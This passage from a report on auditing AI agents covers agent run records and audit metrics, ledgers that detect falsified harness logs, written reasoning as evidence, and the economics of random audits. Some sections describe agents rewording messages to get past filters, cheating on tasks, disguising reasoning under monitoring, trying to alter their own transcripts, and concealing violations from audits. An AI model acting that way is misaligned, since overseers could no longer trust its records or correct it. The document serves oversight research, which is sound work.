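Birhane and colleagues conclude that an audit's goal, target, scope and communication can matter much more than its timing or whether the auditor is internal or external. They asked what happened after publication, whereas the Gujarat experiment mainly tested whether reports were true. In that experiment, auditors reported more honestly after researchers changed how they were chosen and paid. Independence still matters, because publicity for a false report would only make audit-washing more effective. The evidence from Birhane and colleagues is weaker than that from a randomised experiment. Outside academia, they studied prominent organisations and recorded the effects described in documents,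 so they cannot say how often audits succeed or prove which features were responsible.

### The case for imperfect audits

Defenders of these early audits can reply that auditors need practice and that even a flawed audit produces evidence. Some critics partly agree. Wright and colleagues credit Local Law 144 with creating a market for auditors and a setting for trying out methods. Albert accepts that platform audits offer some baseline view of compliance. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists platforms' own benchmarks among the useful disclosures, because outsiders can now argue that a benchmark is too low.

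Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how much missing data mattered in the New York audits only because the law made employers publish the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown. In Europe, the news site Tech Policy Press has built a searchable library of platforms' risk assessments and audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) used it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* to look for patterns in the third round.

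This defence works for audits detailed enough for someone else to check. It hardly applies to private audits, or to published ones that consist mostly of assurances. Audits also don't improve automatically. Albert worries that checklists of documents and controls will become entrenched, and Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 New York audit reports from 2023. Some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one, which made it harder to see whether anything had changed. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive and a duty to keep earlier audits available. Both changes would take little effort and would make even a poor audit more useful.

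## What the record of an agent's run must contain

Tests of a company's email agent can show how often it discloses private information, but an auditor who wants to find out why it did so in a particular email needs the record of that run.

### What changes when a system acts over many steps

The applicant-ranking program turns an application into a score, and one log entry can hold most of what an auditor needs to know about that score. An agent works through a series of steps, many of which have side effects, meaning they change something outside the program. Restarting the run does not undo a sent email or a payment. The steps also depend on one another. The email agent is allowed to read customers' files and to send emails, but an email that quotes from a file might break a rule.

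Agents often retry a step that fails. If a connection drops just after a mail server accepts a message, the harness may send the message twice. Retries can also let an agent use an approval more times than the approver intended. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites research in which an agent could act several times on a single approval because each retry received a new single-use token. The record must therefore show how many times the agent used each approval and which version of the message the approver saw.

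An agent can hand part of a task to another agent, which may call a tool run by a third company. If the record lists only the last program in this chain, nobody can tell from it who started the task. The tools can also change between runs, because their makers update them and some agents pick new ones while they work. Repeating the task a week later may therefore give a different result, so the record must include the version of each tool used in the original run.

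The harness can also change what the model reads during a run. When the conversation gets too long, many harnesses replace the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. In tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summaries kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Suppose an employee starts by telling the agent never to mention account numbers, and a summary drops that instruction. An auditor who has the opening message but not the summary will wrongly conclude that the model ignored an instruction it could still see.

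Small gaps add up over many steps. If the harness has a 99% chance of recording each step in full, and the steps are independent, the chance that it records all 50 steps of a run is

0.99^50 ≈ 0.61

If a harness records each step with 99% reliability and gaps are independent, the chance of a complete record of 200 steps is about 13%. A 95% chance of a complete record of even 50 steps requires about 99.9% reliability per step. Real gaps are often not independent, though. For example, a harness with no field for approvals loses every approval in every run, even if it records everything else reliably.

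### Five conditions for a verdict

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor should be able to state at the end of an audit. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, *ν* is whether the action complied with a stated policy, *r* is the component or chain of components responsible, and *σ* is how the record was protected against changes. Each element depends on a separate condition.

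Action recoverability means that an auditor can tell from the record what the agent did. It has two metrics because a log can include every action without describing any of them, for example if each entry reads only "a tool ran".

Lifecycle coverage means the record shows the phases of the run, such as retries, approvals and hand-overs to other agents. One metric counts the missing phases and the other measures their length, since a missing phase may be one step long or a thousand.

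Policy checkability means software can determine from the record whether the agent followed a rule. Nian and colleagues limit this to structural policies, such as "this tool requires prior approval", and exclude rules that depend on meaning, such as "the email must not let anyone identify the customer".

Responsibility attribution means the auditor can trace an action from the tool that performed it back to the person who set the task. Evidence integrity has four levels: no protection (0), append-only storage (1), a hash chain (2) and digital signatures that outsiders can check (3). The other four conditions depend on integrity, because a secretly edited record may appear to satisfy them.

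### An invented record of the email run

In Nian and colleagues' more complicated version of the misdirected email case, a filter blocks the agent's first attempt, and a person approves the second before the agent sends it. The following table shows such a run with invented details. All five steps are relevant to the company's policies.

| Step | Phase | What happened | What the harness recorded | Necessary fields recorded |
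|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Research | The agent reads a customer's file. | Time, tool and customer number, but not the contents | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | Research | The agent asks an outside service to check the customer's address. | Time and tool, but neither the request nor the reply | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | First attempt | The agent tries to send a draft, and a filter blocks it. | Nothing | None |
| 4 | Approval | A colleague approves a second draft. | Nothing | None |
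| 5 | Sending | The agent sends the second draft. | Time, tool, recipient and delivery status, but not the text | 4 of 5 |

The record includes the tool and the agent for steps 1, 2 and 5, but includes the employee who set the task only for step 5. The harness stores the record in an ordinary database that administrators can edit.

The company has four rules for such runs:

1. The recipient must be on a list of approved addresses.
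2. A colleague must approve the text before the agent sends it.
3. The email must not contain an account number.
4. The agent may give the outside service nothing except a postal address.

The record settles only rule 1. These are the ten metrics for the run:

| Metric | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage rate (ACR) | Share of policy-relevant steps that left any trace in the record | 3/5 = 0.6 |
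| Record fidelity (RF) | Share of the necessary fields present, averaged over the steps that left a trace | (3/4 + 2/4 + 4/5)/3 ≈ 0.68 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Share of phases whose existence and type the record shows | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the missing phases, in steps or time | 2 steps |
| Structural policy decidability rate (SPDR) | Share of policies that the record settles either way | 1/4 = 0.25 |
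| Audit detection latency (ADL) | Time from a violation until an auditor could determine it from the record | Undefined, because the record reveals no violation |
| Attribution completeness (AC) | Share of policy-relevant steps with the whole chain of responsibility | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Attribution chain depth (ACD) | Average number of links shown, starting from whatever carried out the step | (2 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 3)/5 = 1.4 of 3 |
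| Integrity strength (IS) | Level of protection, from 0 to 3 | 0 |
| Verification cost (VC) | Time needed to check the protection of the whole record | Not applicable, as there is no protection to check |

The record covers 60% of the steps, but the complaint depends on the two that are missing. The auditor can establish that the agent sent an email to an approved address at a certain time, but not whether the text contained an account number, whether anyone approved it or what the outside service received. The blocked attempt is also missing, so an agent that worked around a filter looks the same as one that succeeded the first time. The recipient may have kept a copy of the email, but the auditor would be relying on the person who complained. Even the time and address are open to dispute, because an administrator could have edited them.

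If the harness had also recorded the email's text and the approval, including the draft the colleague saw, the auditor could have determined whether the agent followed rules 2 and 3. The SPDR would have risen from 0.25 to 0.75.

Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it reaches a minimum score on six of these metrics and its gap burden doesn't exceed a maximum. The other three, ADL, ACD and VC, describe the quality and cost of an audit and don't affect the result. The averages weight every step and every rule equally, so with ten rules and a minimum SPDR of 0.9, a run could pass even if the one undecidable rule was the ban on account numbers. A company with no rules gets a perfect SPDR of 1 by convention.

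An auditor also can't calculate all of these scores from the record alone, because knowing that the harness recorded three out of five steps requires knowing that there were five. If a phase is missing from the record, it may have gone unrecorded or may never have happened, a problem that Nian and colleagues leave open. They suggest that the harness could mark the start and end of each phase. A developer could also stage runs in which every step is known in advance and compare those steps with what the harness recorded. An auditor investigating a real complaint needs another source of information about what happened.

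### How one missing field can block a verdict

Nian and colleagues prove that a policy is undecidable if even one field it requires is missing from the records of all the steps in the run that could supply the required fields. This follows because deciding the policy requires every one of those fields.

The result follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful for designing a log because it shows that recording more events does not make up for a missing field. If a harness has no field for approvals, rule 2 is undecidable for every email it records, no matter how many emails it records or how detailed the other fields are.

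The proposition is slightly too strong for rules with several conditions. Suppose a rule requires both an approved address and a colleague's approval. If the record shows an unapproved address, the auditor can prove that the agent broke the rule without knowing whether a colleague approved. Proving compliance would still require both fields. A company can therefore list, for each rule, what an auditor would need to prove compliance and what would be enough to prove a breach. This takes little effort before the agent goes into use, but nobody can later recover a field that the harness never recorded and that left no trace elsewhere.

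### Which fields are missing from recorded test runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures on the fields missing from records of agents' runs. The researchers used recorded runs from three public collections rather than running agents themselves. They checked the runs with MonPoly, a program that tests whether a sequence of events follows rules about what must have happened earlier. They looked for explicit approvals and for real timestamps, not just the order of events.

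| Collection | Runs or records | With an explicit approval | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 6,899 | 0 | 0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 (1.2%) | 0 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 (0.4%) | 0 |

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules requiring prior approval for risky actions, such as deleting files, paying money or sending data out. The rules flagged 71.8% of the attacks in STAC and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo, but also 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs. Because the records contained almost no approvals, the rules flagged nearly every risky action, and the researchers acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same.

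MonPoly treats an approval missing from the record as one that nobody gave. That may be acceptable for an alarm, but an auditor who did the same could accuse a company of a breach when it had only failed to record the approval. Under the scheme of Nian and colleagues, a log without an approval field should get the verdict "undecidable".

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals because the user sends one message and the agent then works alone. Adding an approval field to the log would achieve nothing in a system that never asks for approval. In τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the agent has to ask the user before changing anything. Kekatos and colleagues examined 1,980 τ-bench runs and found that the user gave permission before the change in 52.5% of them. These collections were built for research, so the figures do not show what companies record about agents in commercial use.

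Other fields in the record, such as a payment's recipient, help to separate harmful actions from harmless ones. Two of AgentDojo's banking runs consist of the same three steps: the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier the customer has paid before, while in the attack it goes to an account number that appeared only in a malicious email. Kekatos and colleagues changed the rule to flag only payments to unknown recipients, which cut false alarms from 11 of 25 harmless banking runs to six but also lowered the share of successful attacks caught from 79% to 70%.

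Timestamps matter for permissions that expire. If a customer's consent to export data lasts 24 hours, an export after 12 hours is allowed, but the same export after 48 hours is a breach. An auditor who knows only that the export came after the consent can't tell whether it was allowed.

Kekatos and colleagues propose 12 fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after and trust domain (how far the source can be trusted). The harness has all this information when it calls a tool, so recording it should add little overhead. The list would fill many of the gaps in the email example. But it has no field for the chain of delegation and doesn't protect the log against later changes, so a log with all 12 fields could still score badly on attribution and integrity.

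### Tracing standards

Many developers already trace their agents to fix faults. The closest thing to a common format for these traces comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. A trace consists of spans, each of which describes one timed operation, such as a call to a model. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a span for running an agent must name the operation and the provider. It should also give the agent's version and an identifier for the conversation when these are available.

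A trace includes messages, instructions and tool descriptions only if developers switch them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, and advises against recording tool descriptions by default because they can be long. A default trace of the email run would therefore lack the text of the email, and the auditor could not check whether a tool's description had changed since the day before. The fields for running an agent also don't include one for approvals.

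*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the generative AI conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and that, as of 21 August, they were still marked as under development and had no official release. The people writing them could therefore still add approvals before developers come to depend on the current fields.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a more detailed record, in which the harness writes an entry whenever it moves information, for example from a web page into the prompt, from the prompt into a summary or from one agent to another. Each entry would include the source of the information and the level of trust the harness assigns to it. Where relevant, it would also include the approval in force, how many times the agent has used that approval and any constraints that a summary left out. Undoing a failed attempt would also require an entry, because the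 server may still hold traces of it. In tests they cite, leftover data from an abandoned attempt changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though its text was no longer in the prompt.

They tried the design on 240 scripted runs, half of which contained a planted fault such as a reused approval or a dropped constraint.

| Record | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120 clean runs) |
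|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 | 42 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
| Shah and Kathrotia's record | 118 | 0 |

The OpenTelemetry-style record led to so many false alarms because it didn't preserve approvals, which made legitimate actions look unauthorised. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the record with the extra fields and the faults, so the result mainly shows that those fields catch the problems they were meant to catch. It doesn't show how common such faults are. The extra logging took a median of less than a tenth of a millisecond per entry, excluding checks that call a model.

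### The evidence from Nian and colleagues

Nian and colleagues argue that poor records are widespread, that good ones don't take excessive resources to keep, and that some information survives even without logs. They offer one study for each claim, and all three studies use tools they developed.

Nian and colleagues based their claim that poor records are widespread on a program that scans source code for security flaws. It produced 617 findings in six well-known open-source agent projects and rated 269 critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not measure records, and an insecure program can still log everything it does. The count may also include many false alarms. When they scanned the AI assistant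 OpenClaw with a later version of the program, automatic sorting classed 615 of the 680 findings as probably false.

The program Aegis intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against the company's policies, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It also writes a signed, hash-chained log entry. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than about 23 milliseconds. Users would not notice this delay, because a model usually takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. These figures exclude the time a held call waits for a person, which could be hours.

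Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the attacks were a random sample of real ones, which they were not, blocking all 48 would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 6%. If false alarms are independent, about 45% of harmless runs with 50 tool calls would contain at least one. A company that got tired of them might loosen the policies, although it could instead turn off blocking and keep recording.

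The study of missing logs used a method that slightly alters each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens (the short pieces of text that models produce) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all information about the agents' identities, accuracy at identifying agents fell to 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

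This method works only if the developer built it in before the run, and it only identifies who wrote a text. An auditor could not use it to find out which tools the writer called or whether anyone approved the email, or to prove that nobody had altered a log.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not done a complete audit, in which they would measure all five conditions on one working system and reach a verdict. All their evidence comes from open-source software, and commercial systems may keep better records that the public can't see. The studies provide good evidence that companies could record much more with little loss of speed, but they don't show that auditors would reach better verdicts as a result.

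### Whether observability, blocking or alignment is enough

Current tracing tools leave gaps, though a company that already uses them may feel that it needs nothing more. The tools' makers could fill these gaps by adding approvals, chains of responsibility and signatures. The result would largely be the audit record that Nian and colleagues want.

An agent's run needs a record even when a filter blocks harmful actions. Stopping a harmful email is worth more to the customer than explaining it afterwards, but a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one needs a trace, and someone has to be able to find out who overrode a block. In the email example, the filter blocked the first draft, and the agent rewrote the email until it got through. An auditor would need both the first draft and the one that got through to tell whether the agent had removed the account number or only disguised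 it. Recording also adds little work, since the program that checks a call already has most of the information that belongs in the record.

Audits would still be useful if models were better aligned, although some people expect them to become less important. Better-aligned models should cause fewer breaches, but many failures start outside the model, for instance when a tool changes, an outside service returns the wrong customer's data or a colleague approves an email without reading it. The company would also need records to show that its agent was behaving well. These reasons for auditing are weaker for an agent that only reads public web pages than for one that can send customers' data to strangers.

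Another objection is that detailed records are expensive and intrude on privacy. The record of the email run would contain the private information that the company should have protected. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, redacting and encrypting, but concede they have not established which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues want developers to publish a short Auditability Card for each agent system, much as they publish model cards. The card has six questions, and the paper includes a completed card for Aegis as an example.

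| Question | Answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with arguments, output, time and policy decision |
| Which phases of a run does it cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which policies can software check? | Configurable structural rules, with the decision stored beside each call |
| What chain of responsibility is available? | The component that acted and its session, but only part of the chain before it |
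| What protects the record from changes? | Signatures and a hash chain (level 3) |
| What happens if logs are missing? | No built-in recovery |

The card would help a company choose between agents because it makes gaps easy to see. A buyer whose agents delegate work to other firms would know from the second and fourth answers that Aegis alone is not enough. But developers fill in the card themselves, so its answers, like those in a model card, are unverified until somebody checks them. A buyer could do this by asking the developer to run a staged task and comparing the log with the card.

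Representatives of AI developers, governments and universities endorsed a similar idea after an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026. The meeting led to ten principles for managing the risks of agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run.

Under the principle, the agent's developer should log inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, as well as the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The deployer should protect the log from tampering and set up alerts. When several agents work together, the operator of the software that coordinates them has to keep their records consistent, even across companies. The guidance sets no minimum scores, so it does not specify how complete a record has to be.

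It also asks developers to let users inspect what an agent did on their behalf, which the card does not mention. An employee who could inspect the email run could have noticed the blocked first draft before the recipient complained.

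## Checking whether an agent's record is true

A record can contain every field an auditor needs and still be false. Suppose the email agent's harness records that a colleague approved the message at 10:40, although nobody had seen it, and then adds the entry to a hash chain. The chain will still pass verification, because it shows only that nobody has changed the entry since it was added.

Omissions are even harder to find than false entries. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why with two hypothetical runs. In the first, the agent follows every rule. In the second, it takes the same actions plus one that breaks a rule, and whoever keeps the log leaves that action out. Both runs produce the same log, so the log can't support a finding that the agent complied. The auditor needs evidence that would differ between the two runs, such as a list of actions written by someone else,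 but by default no such list exists. The paper adds that agents often record the approvals people give them. Even a genuine approval entry doesn't show that the person understood the system's limits.

Some designers of sealed logs accept this limit. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) describe a log that regularly publishes a fingerprint of its entries on a public blockchain, so that two companies in a dispute can check it without agreeing on whom to trust. In tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. But they state that completeness is not a goal, since the log protects only the events that reach it. It also can't guarantee that entries are true if they were written after an attacker took over the machine.

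### Records with only one writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check its record. They first examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness writes the record. Thirteen keep no audit log that preserves its history, and the other three keep an append-only log that an outsider has to take on trust.

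A language model did the scoring and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no record that an outsider could check. The study left out products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code, and these products may keep better records.

To test whether a hash chain exposes false records when the program writing them is at fault, the researchers added one to aider, a coding assistant, and made aider write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, it left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a statement that every test had passed, which the model had never said. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

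Records also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent refuses the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the refusal. It also discards some calls with an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent's records omitted 37 of the 412 tool calls, and 19 of the runs were missing at least one. Refused calls have no side effects, but an auditor may still need to know what an agent tried to do, as with the blocked first draft of the email.

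The model affects how often SWE-agent's records would mislead a reader. With Claude Sonnet 5, only four of 28 would have. A company that switches to a new model but keeps the same harness could therefore end up with worse records without noticing. Across all five harnesses in the study, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of them came from SWE-agent.

### What a reader can learn from a record

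To test whether an experienced reader would notice that something is wrong, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt 14 programming tasks twice each, for a total of 140 runs of up to seven minutes. Eight tasks recreated faults from real incidents, and six came from a standard benchmark.

Three language models then read the records. With each record they received two items the harness had not written: the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault in the code, decide whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages they relied on. A program then labelled each quotation by its author. Evidence counted as corroborated unless it was the agent's own words.

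| Reader | Named the fault | Evidence it called corroborated | Evidence actually corroborated | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 87% | 69% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 96% | 41% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 94% | 48% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 runs | Not measured | Not measured | 37% | 10% |

Records are useful for finding faults. When the models saw only the final code, they named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But Claude named it in 64% of runs when it saw only the failing test and the code changes, so part of its success did not depend on the harness's record.

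All three models overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even under a generous standard that counted tool results the harness itself had filed. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from text written outside the harness, all of it in the two added items. Before running the tasks again with GPT-5.5, the researchers predicted that Claude's gap would be at least 10 points, and it was 30. An auditor who uses a model to summarise a record should therefore have a program trace each quotation to its author, instead of asking the model how well supported its answer is.

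For the question about alterations, the researchers removed, changed or added one item in a copy of each of 115 records. They refined the changes until a Claude model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. A DeepSeek model still picked the altered one 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The human panel did worse than Claude on both altered and unaltered records. The panel had twenty people, and three of them judged each copy by majority vote. The panelists were volunteers who knew the researchers, so professional auditors might do better.

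The share of flags that are correct depends on how common altered records are. If one record in ten were altered, about 51% of Claude's flags would be correct, compared with 30% of the human panel's, 21% of DeepSeek's and 18% of Gemini's. Gemini found the most altered records, but it also flagged two out of five unaltered ones.

When the researchers asked directly whether each aider record was faithful, Claude flagged all 14 falsified records that contained the invented statement, and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when they asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time. Neither model could recognise a missing reply. Claude flagged seven of the 14 records that lacked a reply and five of 13 honest records, while DeepSeek flagged eight of the 14 that lacked a reply and 11 of 14 honest records.

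More capable models have come out since, and they may be better at spotting suspicious entries. But no reader can find an omission that leaves the record looking exactly like an honest one.

### How a ledger works

Dai and colleagues propose a second account of the run, called a ledger, which a process outside the harness's control writes. The design relies on the fact that every harness has to call the model and act on its surroundings, so a separate program can record what passes at both points. It works as follows:

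1. The harness can reach the model only through a logging program, which stores every request and reply.
2. The sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent works, logs each program that starts, each file that changes and, in the later version, whether each program reported success or failure when it ended.
3. The ledger's software links the entries in a hash chain and gets an outside timestamp for the latest one. Another small program copies the harness's record as it grows, so later edits to the record show up.
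4. After the run, software divides the record into units, each of which is one piece of the model's text, the contents of one tool call or one tool result.
5. The software looks for each of the ledger's units in the record. If one is missing, the harness left it out.
6. The software looks for each of the record's units in the ledger. If one is missing there, the harness invented or changed it.

The last step needs exceptions, because harnesses legitimately write a few things to the record that they never send to the model. The exceptions depend on a unit's position in the record, so a false entry can't qualify just by using the right phrase.

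In the email example, the blocked first draft reached the harness as a reply from the model, so the ledger would contain it and step 5 would show that it was missing from the record. The colleague's approval is harder to check because it passes between a person and the harness, so the ledger would be missing it whether it was genuine or invented. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a digital signature that ties the approver to the specific action, which would fill this gap if the harness didn't have the approver's key.

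Logging to the ledger adds only about a millisecond to each model call. The core of the system is about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. The ledger needs to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks, although the version the researchers built took up 2.78 times as much.

### How well the comparison works

The comparison detected all 28 falsified aider records that had passed the hash-chain check. The researchers then tested it on other records one at a time, without the originals, as an auditor would have to.

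| Test | Altered records found | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out records from runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 with all exceptions; 37 of 115 with those named beforehand |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The test on three harnesses with GPT-5.5 is the most convincing, because the researchers fixed every rule and exception before the first run. The comparison also reported missing tool calls in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, but SWE-agent had in fact left those calls out. The software raised no false alarms, and its rules were still strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared 199 unaltered records with the ledger of a different task, it flagged every one.

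With no false alarms in 84 records, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3.5% if the records are independent. The records come from only 14 tasks, so this limit is less certain.

The held-out result should be treated with more caution. The researchers had named three kinds of exception before they read those records, and with only these the software wrongly flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of the 37 involved the last tool result of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. The researchers then added exceptions that reduced the false alarms to one, but a reduction was expected because they wrote the new exceptions to fit those false alarms. If one record in ten were altered, about 92% of flags would be correct with all the exceptions, and only about 25% with the original three. An auditor who applies the method to an unfamiliar harness should expect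 to spend some time adjusting the rules before the flags are reliable, and should then test the adjusted rules on new records.

The result for the last two harnesses also depends on a later correction. The scoring program registered in advance couldn't properly read one harness's database and found only three of its eight omissions. With the database decoded, the same comparison found all eight.

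Finally, the researchers gave a language model the rules, the exceptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. Over two rounds, 35 of its 100 attempts got past the original rules, all through the same gap. With a one-line fix made after the first round, the rules caught all 50 attempts in the second, but they also wrongly flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness. The original test results therefore overstate how well the rules would detect false entries made by someone who had studied them.

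### Blind spots and the honest-operator assumption

The ledger can't confirm the prompts that a harness writes, because there is no second source for them. It also has no copy of the last tool result and records only whether the program that produced it reported success. One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test was in such a result.

The problem is more serious if the harness gives the model the same false information that it writes in the record, because the model's account then agrees with the record. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness report failed tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. The sandbox's log of how the test program ended revealed the false report in all 11 runs where a test had failed, and it raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

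Two of the falsified runs ended with the fault still in the code. When Claude saw only the record, it correctly said that the fault remained in both. When it also saw the ledger, it said that the agent had fixed the fault. Two runs are weak evidence, but adding the ledger also barely changed how often models named the fault in the main experiment. The benefit comes from having software compare the two accounts, not from giving both to a reader.

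The method also assumes that the harness can't write to the ledger or bypass the logging program, and that whoever operates the ledger is honest. The researchers enforced the first assumption in the GPT-5.5 runs by closing every other network connection. The second is harder to justify in an audit, because the company being audited may operate the ledger. If it also controls the harness, it could rewrite both.

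The model's provider may hold its own copies of the model calls, which the company can't change. For the main GPT-5.5 test, the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the ledger exactly, but for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no outside provider, and an AI developer testing its own agents is the provider. In both cases, an auditor can still use the ledger to detect a faulty harness, but not a dishonest company.

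*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) builds this concern into a grading scheme for audits of agents. In one example, an agent checks a company's purchase orders against invoices, and the company's internal audit team has a second agent repeat the checks using logs that the operator can rewrite. This audit gets a grade of 0, the same as if the first agent had vouched for itself. Grade 3 requires a different party to take charge, and better technology can't substitute for that. An outside auditor, or a regulator with the power to require it, could therefore make the ledger much more valuable by keeping it, or at least by receiving its fingerprints during the run.

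All of this evidence comes from short programming tasks in a sandbox. An agent that works for days and delegates to other companies' agents would need a ledger at each company, and nobody in these studies has tried that.

### Written reasoning as evidence

An auditor who wants to know why an agent sent an email can read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. A ledger can prove that the model wrote this reasoning, but not that it describes what led to the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it well established that a model's written plan can differ from the strategy it follows.

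The reasoning is still useful, especially on difficult tasks. According to the same report, models can solve some tasks only if certain content appears in their reasoning. On those tasks, a reader has a better chance of seeing a plan that the model needed to write down. On an easy task, the model may not need to write anything about the decision that matters.

An auditor should also treat incriminating and innocent reasoning differently. If the email agent wrote that it would reword the message to get past the filter, the auditor could compare the two drafts to see whether it did. If it didn't write this, the auditor has learned little, because the agent could have reworded the message for that purpose without saying so.

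Training can make innocent-looking reasoning even less informative. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them, and its reasoning may look equally clean either way. The developer can tell which happened only by counting shortcuts in the model's actions. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that monitoring may have a similar effect, pushing agents to disguise what they write if the overseer's rules conflict with their objectives. Auditors should therefore ask whether the model's reasoning ever affected its rewards in training, even by accident.

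The problem may be getting worse. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They argue that its form varies between models, that it may contain private or proprietary information, and that providers may forbid customers to store it. These are real difficulties, but leaving the reasoning out also discards leads the auditor could have checked. A company could keep it in a restricted store and label it as the model's own account.

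An agent's report on its finished work deserves the same caution. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on cheating in programming tasks, the researchers stored a record of every action where the agents could not reach it. They concluded that an agent's own report is a weak safeguard. Stating the rule in one added sentence worked better and stopped the cheating in every model they tested.

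### Protecting the evidence

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) writes for METR that current systems still seem relatively bad at concealment and that recent incidents left many traces in reasoning and logs. But those traces help only if the agent can't interfere with them, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their transcripts in the July 2026 incident.

Rein argues that developers should treat everything an agent produces as untrusted input (data that might be an attack) and treat the tools that record and display the agent's work as critical to security. The display tools matter because most reviewers never see the raw log. If a viewer leaves out an entry, those reviewers will miss it even when the log is complete. An auditor could check for omissions by comparing a sample of runs in the viewer with the stored files.

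### When random audits deter concealment

Protecting the evidence also affects whether audits can deter misconduct. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) studies this with an economic model. It starts from a classic result about law enforcement, that a violation isn't worthwhile if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so inspections can be rare if the penalty is severe. Penalties for people are limited by what they can pay, but an AI developer writes the agent's training objective and can make the penalty in it as large as it likes.

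Concealment changes the calculation. In simplified form, the share of runs that the developer has to audit is

*p* ≥ (*g* − *k*) / (*d* × *s*)

where *g* is the agent's gain from breaking the rule instead of following it, *k* is what concealment costs the agent, *d* is the chance that an audit still detects the violation, and *s* is the penalty. The inequality has to hold for every method of concealment available to the agent.

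Suppose the gain is 10 and the penalty is 1,000. Without concealment, auditing 1% of runs is enough. If the agent can halve the chance of detection, but doing so reduces its gain to 8, the developer has to audit 8/(0.5 × 1,000), or 1.6%, of runs. Making the penalty ten times larger would reduce that to 0.16%.

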